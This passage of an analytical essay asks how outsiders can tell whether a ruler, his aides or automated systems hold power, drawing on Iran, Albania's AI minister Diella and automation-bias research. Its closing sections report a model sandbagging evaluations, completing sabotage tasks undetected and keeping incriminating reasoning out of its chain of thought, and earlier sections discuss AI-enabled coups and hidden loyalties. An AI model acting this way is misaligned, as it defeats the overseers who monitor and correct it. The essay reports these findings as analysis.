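The regime has released pictures of the Supreme Leader in place of public appearances. In March Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said that a portrait widely published by Iranian media seemed to have been manipulated with AI, NDTV reported. In July CBC's *Fact check* (2026) found that Google's AI tools had edited or generated the latest photograph in Iranian media. In September *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán también está creada* (Díaz-Merry, 2026), a check by Spain's public broadcaster, reached a similar conclusion about a new official photograph.

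The claim that Iran broadcast synthetic video of Mojtaba Khamenei is much weaker. In early April a clip appeared to show him entering a military operations room. Al Bawaba's *Iran posts first video of Mojtaba Khamenei inside military operations room* said a military spokesman had shared it first. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) judged it probably AI-generated but found no record that the state news agency or broadcaster had released it. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, said the regime was circulating a series of such clips, but Antena 3's *Un video fake în care apare un Mojtaba Khamenei generat cu AI* (2026) noted that this one had not run on official channels. State media did release a Lego-style film of his appointment, but it was obviously not real footage. His opponents use AI as well. Lead Stories traced a video of a crowd cheering a cardboard cutout of him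 to real footage of officials presenting his framed portrait.

An altered portrait suggests that officials had no recent photograph of the Supreme Leader they were willing to publish. That is consistent with disfigurement, strict secrecy or death, so the portrait doesn't show that he is dead or powerless.

Synthetic images do more to weaken the old test of whether people can see and hear the ruler. In 2022, footage of Xi Jinping at an exhibition was enough to end a coup rumour. Suppose nobody can fake footage, and new footage is 90% likely if a ruler is well and 1% likely if he is incapacitated. The likelihood ratio is then 90. If his officials can make convincing fakes and would do so 45% of the time when he is incapacitated, the ratio falls to 2.

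Genuine footage also becomes easier to dismiss. On 22 November, media linked to the Guard released a video of the meeting that elected Khamenei. Azarmehr (2026), in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, wondered whether the video was AI-generated, because three clerics hardly moved. His stronger objection is that it shows about 30 clerics, while the official account says that 59 attended.

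Khamenei's written messages are weak evidence that he is alive and alert, since anyone with access to his office could have written them. They closely echo his father's language, but either a loyal son or an experienced speechwriter could have done that. A long conversation with a foreign envoy who was free to describe it afterwards would be much harder to fake. It would show that Khamenei was alive and alert, but not that anyone obeyed him.

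### Cases that could settle it

- The council approves a settlement with the United States and Khamenei refuses to confirm it. If the council gives way, he has at least a veto.
- Iran signs and keeps a settlement that the Guard's commanders have publicly opposed. They would then not be in charge of the country's most important decision.
- Rezaei or Vahidi loses his post against his will. If the job goes to someone with ties to Khamenei and none to the Guard, Khamenei probably wanted the change.
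- A minister defies one of Rezaei's deputies. The winner would show whether the secretariat can overrule the elected government.

The existing example of a conflict is Pezeshkian's retreat over his apology to the Gulf countries. It suggests that the Guard could overrule the president, but Reuters reported it on 7 March, the day before Khamenei became leader, so it isn't evidence of how much power Khamenei holds.

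Even a clear outcome might not establish that Khamenei had decided it. Outsiders know his wishes only through his office, his website and officials who say they have met him, and the people who control these channels would be the ones ruling if he were a figurehead. If a statement in his name refused to confirm a settlement, it could have come from an aide who opposed the deal. An envoy who had spoken to him alone beforehand could help to rule that out.

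## Signs that a ruler has become a figurehead to automated systems

In Iran, outsiders can at least name the people who might be ruling in Khamenei's place. A future ruler could also lose his authority to software that drafts budgets, ranks candidates for promotion and recommends arrests. Nobody knows of a regime where this has happened, so observers have to work out what signs they would expect if the ruler still held power and if the software did, with no archive to check them against.

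There are three hypotheses to compare:

- Ruler command: the ruler sets the system's aims, and its outputs follow his wishes.
- Keeper rule: the keepers, who build, configure, supply and can switch off the system, use it to get what they want, and the ruler signs the results.
- Machine rule: the system's outputs settle matters even when the ruler and the keepers would both have chosen something else.

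An automated system can rule without having goals of its own. Suppose a system drafts the budget that should produce the most growth. The ruler and the system's keepers would like to spend more on villages, but nobody can work out the effects of a different budget before the deadline, and the officials who changed last year's draft were blamed for a shortfall, so the draft passes unchanged. Dahl's measure of power also applies here, by comparing how likely the villages are to lose funding with the system and without it.

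### The arguments for machine rule and keeper rule

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something like machine rule is plausible. According to the paper, states have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. AI could remove this dependence, and governments have strong reasons to let it. A state that relies on people may fall behind its rivals. Software is also cheaper and faster than a bureaucracy, and if a leader controls it, it doesn't take bribes or build a following.

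Politicians might still formally make the decisions while depending on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Anyone who wanted to review the AI's work might need more AI to do it. This could happen without anyone plotting it, because leaders who refuse to delegate would lose ground to those who do.

The argument is mostly about citizens and humanity, and it rests on incentives because no state has yet gone this way. The promise of control would probably appeal most to a dictator, but it also depends on his actually controlling the software. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The process might stall if AI damaged the institutions that supply its chips and electricity. That is a reasonable objection to the most extreme outcomes,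 but a ruler could lose control of budgets or promotions well before any of them occurred.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, worry more about people using AI to seize power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and AI could do their work instead. The report describes three ways this could happen: a leader could have systems built to be loyal to him personally, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that everyone else trusts, or a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems. Systems loyal to the leader would give him an extreme form of ruler command. A hidden loyalty could produce keeper rule without the ruler's knowledge, since he would think the system was his.

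A coup of this kind could also make machine rule more likely, because a group that has replaced its human subordinates with AI has few people left to check what the AI is doing.

In the next few years, a ruler seems more likely to lose power to the aides who run the government's automated systems than to the systems themselves. Aides have long controlled what rulers read, but for the systems to hold power, those aides would also have to lose control of them or stop paying attention. Who holds power could also differ by subject, with the ruler commanding the army's systems while nobody really controls the one that sets food prices.

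### Which of the old signs still work

Much of Kremlinology relies on clues that software doesn't leave, such as who stands beside the leader at a parade, whose old classmates get promoted and who misses a meeting because of a stroke. The ruler's own appearances are also weaker evidence now that officials can synthesise them, as the doubtful portraits of Khamenei suggest. His illnesses could become harder to notice from the regime's output, because an automated system could keep issuing decrees while he was in hospital.

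The keepers of these systems have careers, so the traditional methods still work on them. An analyst can check whether the head of the state computing agency places former colleagues in ministries, who replaces him when he leaves, and whether anyone can dismiss him. These checks help test whether the keepers hold power, but finding no powerful keeper doesn't establish that a system does. Dahl's test for hidden elites also applies, so an analyst who claims that a system holds power must name it and the decisions it supposedly controls.

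Of the methods used in Kremlinology, studying cases of conflict applies best to automated systems. It requires knowing only what each party wanted and what happened, whether a person or a machine holds power.

### Why a low override rate is weak evidence

Aghion and Tirole's formula for the rubber stamp shows how much a busy ruler might leave to a system. E is now the chance that he learns the facts of a decision for himself, and e is the chance that the system produces a workable proposal. If E = 0.05 and e = 0.95, the system's proposal goes through unchecked with probability

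(1 − 0.05) × 0.95 = 0.90.

The ruler picks his own favourite in 5% of cases, and in the remaining 5% or so nothing happens. E includes only what he learns without the system's help. A ruler who carefully reads every page of a briefing the system wrote could still have an E close to zero.

The keepers may do some checking too. If they examine one in ten of the cases the ruler doesn't, they cover 9.5% of all decisions (0.95 × 0.10), and about 81% (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95) go through without anybody checking. These figures understate the keepers' power, because the keepers can set the system's aims once and then leave it alone.

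The 90% figure measures how often nobody with the right to decide checks the proposal. Neither it nor a count of the ruler's overrides shows how often he would have disagreed. The table compares two invented rulers who each receive 1,000 recommendations.

| | Perfect service | Abdication |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations he would reject if he knew the facts | 10 | 200 |
| Recommendations he overrides | 10 | 10 |
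| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of conflicts he wins | 100% | 5% |

Suppose two rulers receive the same number of recommendations from automated systems, and each overrides 10. The first is perfectly served and overrides every recommendation he would dislike. The second has abdicated and notices only 10 of the 200 he would dislike. Their override rates are identical, but if an outsider picks a conflict between ruler and system at random, the first ruler will always have won it, while the second will have won only one time in 20.

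Outsiders hear about the famous conflicts, which are also the ones a distracted ruler is most likely to notice. A ruler who has lost control of nearly everything could therefore still win most of the disputes that reach the newspapers. His record on dull questions, such as grain quotas or the promotion of colonels, would be better evidence of his power if outsiders could find out what he wanted.

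A system can also lower the override rate by adapting to the ruler. If its operators regularly retrain it on which proposals he signed, the rate may fall because the proposals suit him better, much as Hitler's officials tried to anticipate what he wanted. But it may equally fall because the proposals leave out details he would object to.

### What people do with automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without properly checking it against other evidence. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same problems. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when reliable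 gauges contradicted them.

However, people may not trust computers more than human advisers. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. If rulers respond the same way, a trusted minister could gain as much influence as a computer, though he couldn't draft thousands of decisions a day.

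Public officials vary widely in how closely they follow automated recommendations. In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks changed the software's choice in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. In Kentucky, by contrast, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

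Officials can sometimes tell when a computer is wrong. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff at an American child-protection hotline where a fault had made the software show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. This was probably because they also had the details of the call.

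A formal check can also involve little actual checking. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments, including Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify people as targets. The army said its analysts verified each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative journalists reported that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was male. If the reports are right, the analysts had almost no real authority over the decisions they formally approved.

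These studies are about clerks, judges, students and soldiers, so they apply only imperfectly to a ruler. Although a dictator has even less time than a clerk, no supervisor will punish him for disagreeing with the computer, so a 1% override rate would be more surprising for him than for a Polish job centre. To judge how surprising, outsiders would need to know how often he reversed his human officials before the system came into use.

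### Eight signs

The table gives what each hypothesis predicts, and an ordinary reason why an observer might see a worrying result anyway.

| Sign | Ruler command | Keeper rule | Machine rule | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | They last | They last only if the keepers don't mind | Officials drift back to the system's answer, whatever the keepers say | He changed his mind |
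| Time per decision | Long on whatever he cares about | Short for him, longer for the keepers | Short for everybody | The decisions are routine |
| Independent information | He has human sources and acts on them | The keepers choose what reaches him | Nobody can check the system's figures | War or illness has isolated him |
| Agenda | He raises subjects that nobody proposed | New subjects suit the keepers | New subjects come from the system's reports | He has delegated planning |
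| Replacing or stopping the system | He has done it | The keepers can do it and he can't | Both have tried and failed | It works well |
| Treatment of keepers | He dismisses and rotates them | They gain posts and survive failures | They come and go, and policy stays the same | Good engineers are scarce |
| Policy against his known wishes | Rare, and he soon corrects it | Common, and it suits the keepers | Common, and it suits neither | He compromised |
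| Speeches | He can explain and depart from them | They match the keepers' views | They match the system's reports, and nobody can explain them | All rulers use speechwriters |

Outsiders could check whether a ruler's overrides last by following them for about a year. For example, the ruler might publicly strike a general from a promotion list in March, only for the general to get the same rank in September. One such case means little, because the general may have apologised. If most of the people the ruler strikes off are later promoted anyway, the overrides aren't lasting.

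Analysts can use the number of published decrees to estimate the most time a ruler could spend on each one. If he signs 60 a day and works for ten hours, he can give each an average of ten minutes at most, and less if he also spends the afternoon at a factory. But a low average is also normal for dominant rulers. Stalin left most decisions to others in his last years and still won the conflicts he cared about. A better sign that a ruler has become a figurehead would be that he never spends days on one question and then changes the outcome.

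Outsiders can check whether the ruler has independent information by looking for unannounced visits to the provinces, human inspectors who report directly to him, and private meetings with people who bring bad news. A second AI system helps only if it has different suppliers and data; otherwise it's another case of circular reporting. A foreign envoy could tell the ruler something in private that his officials don't know. If policy soon changes to reflect it, what the ruler hears still matters, although he could have passed the news to the systems' keepers and let them decide.

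The ruler himself may not know whether he is in charge. He could find out by reversing a random selection of the system's recommendations and sending inspectors to see whether local officials carried out his orders. A ruler who does this regularly is unlikely to remain a figurehead without knowing it. Outsiders might hear about the inspections even if they never learn the results.

Control of the agenda is harder to observe, because a ruler can choose freely from a list and still have little power if somebody else wrote it. The best sign that he sets the agenda may be an expensive personal project that no sensible adviser would have suggested. Khrushchev's Virgin Lands campaign would probably have passed this test. The lack of such projects is weak evidence that a ruler doesn't set the agenda, since some dominant rulers are cautious.

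Analysts comparing policy with the ruler's wishes might have an advantage that Kremlinologists lacked if the regime uses a commercial AI model that outsiders can use too. They could give the model the public facts about a decision and compare its recommendation with what the regime did. A match wouldn't be evidence of the model's influence if several models and most human experts recommend the same thing. A series of matches with one model's unusual recommendations would be more suggestive, especially if the ruler had spoken against them. The comparison would still be rough, because outsiders wouldn't have the regime's secret information or know how its officials had configured the model.

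Speeches are the weakest of the eight signs because an AI system could write them under all three hypotheses, as aides have always done. A long unscripted conversation in which the ruler explains which options he rejected, and why, would be better evidence that he understands the decisions made in his name. He would still need to win a conflict to show that he makes them.

### Changing one part at a time

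The evidence about switching systems off comes closest to an experiment. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues examined, officials formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck, a pilot for detecting welfare fraud that Amsterdam ended after a series of bias audits. Lavender may also have gone out of use, and the other four were expanding. Amsterdam's decision shows that the city still controlled SlimmeCheck, but few people depended on it. A ruler could find it much harder to stop a system that had run the tax office for ten years if the staff who knew how to do the work had left.

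If nobody ever switches a system off, outsiders can't tell whether the ruler is unable to or just satisfied with it. They can learn more by watching what happens when one part of the arrangement changes and the others stay the same:

- The ruler dies or openly changes his mind. If policy changes accordingly, that favours ruler command.
- New keepers take over under the same ruler. If policy moves towards what they are known to want, that favours keeper rule.
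- The regime installs a new version of the software. If policy changes in a way that neither the ruler nor the keepers had asked for, and they fail to change it back, that favours machine rule.
- The system breaks down for a month. If the regime's decisions stay much the same, the system probably wasn't determining them.

Each comparison can mislead, because a new ruler may agree with the old one and keepers could use a software update to hide a change they wanted. The last part of the test for machine rule therefore matters most. A strange decision after an update may be an ordinary bug, and it is a sign of lost control only if people with the power to fix it try and fail.

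The treatment of the engineers who maintain the automated systems is most informative when something changes. If a system makes a disastrous error and the ruler dismisses the engineers, he is probably more powerful than they are. If the engineers blame a minister and the minister loses his job, they may be more powerful than they look. Rich rewards for engineers are much weaker evidence of their power, because a dominant ruler would also pay well for people he couldn't easily replace.

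### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot on the government's website. On screen it appears as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), Bisha has sued the government, saying she agreed to let it use her face and voice only for the website's assistant.

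Diella's title did not give it a minister's formal authority. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The presidential decree appointing the cabinet didn't list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month after the announcement, there was no evidence that the system decided anything, and the government had not published its code, training data or arrangements for human supervision.

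Diella is therefore almost the reverse of a ruler who has become a figurehead to software, since people hold the authority behind its title. A Kremlinologist who judged power in the Albanian cabinet by publicity in the autumn of 2025 might have wrongly ranked Diella near the top.

Still, the case shows why outsiders should look at who controls an automated system. According to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, the opposition politician Sali Berisha asked parliament, "Who will control Diella?" Diella was developed by the National Agency for the Information Society, which is under the prime minister's authority. Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. Tirana Times reported that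 the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest. The investigation was still open when Diella completed a year as minister, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

These are accusations, and none of the reports says that Diella had any part in the tenders. But Rama has said it will eventually help evaluate bids. Whoever configured such a system could favour a company by changing how it scores experience or price, without touching any individual tender. Rama joked in October 2025 that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". Diella's future decisions would be an example of ruler command if he is right about that loyalty, but of keeper rule if the agency could change the scoring without his noticing.

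Diella's reputation could also make its decisions harder to reverse. Arab News quotes the philosopher and AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who worried that people can't go against the decisions of a machine that politicians present as perfect. A minister who overrode an "incorruptible" system would look corrupt even if the system had made a mistake. Outsiders would see few overrides because ministers would want to avoid that embarrassment.

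### Evidence from inside AI companies

No government publishes figures on how much authority it has handed to AI, but the AI company Anthropic has tried to measure something similar in its own work. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work, so "leads" doesn't mean that Claude has the final say.

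The index is a better attempt than a count of output to measure who directs the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure measures output, and a system could write all the code without having any say in what to build.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Suppose that Claude really led 15% of the work, and that the rating model correctly identified all of it but also wrongly credited Claude with 13% of the rest. The index would be 15% + 0.13 × 85% = 26%. A constant error of this size can't explain the rise, because it would have made the February figure at least 13%. The rise could be misleading only if the rating method or the kind of work had also changed. Human raters could check this by scoring a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

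Even a perfectly accurate index would not show what happens when Claude and its supervisors disagree. It would be more useful to know how often the researchers preferred a different plan and got it. An index published by a regime would be even less useful to outsiders, because the people who control the system would also control the index.

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Engineers inside a company or government can read this text, which outsiders cannot see, or have another model monitor it. If a system regularly steered decisions away from what its operators wanted, the engineers might see this in its chain of thought.

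The chain of thought has recently become a less reliable source. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

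The results make a clean record less reassuring, though they don't suggest that Astra is steering anybody's decisions. To use invented figures, suppose that keepers see a 10% chance that their system is working against their aims, and that a sound system has a clean record 98% of the time. If a bad system would leave visible traces 80% of the time, a clean record lowers the keepers' estimate from 10% to about 2%. If it would leave traces only 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 7%.

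Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several AI safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable. If companies don't agree on one, the people responsible for a future system may have to judge it as outsiders do, by trying to change its decisions and seeing whether the changes last.
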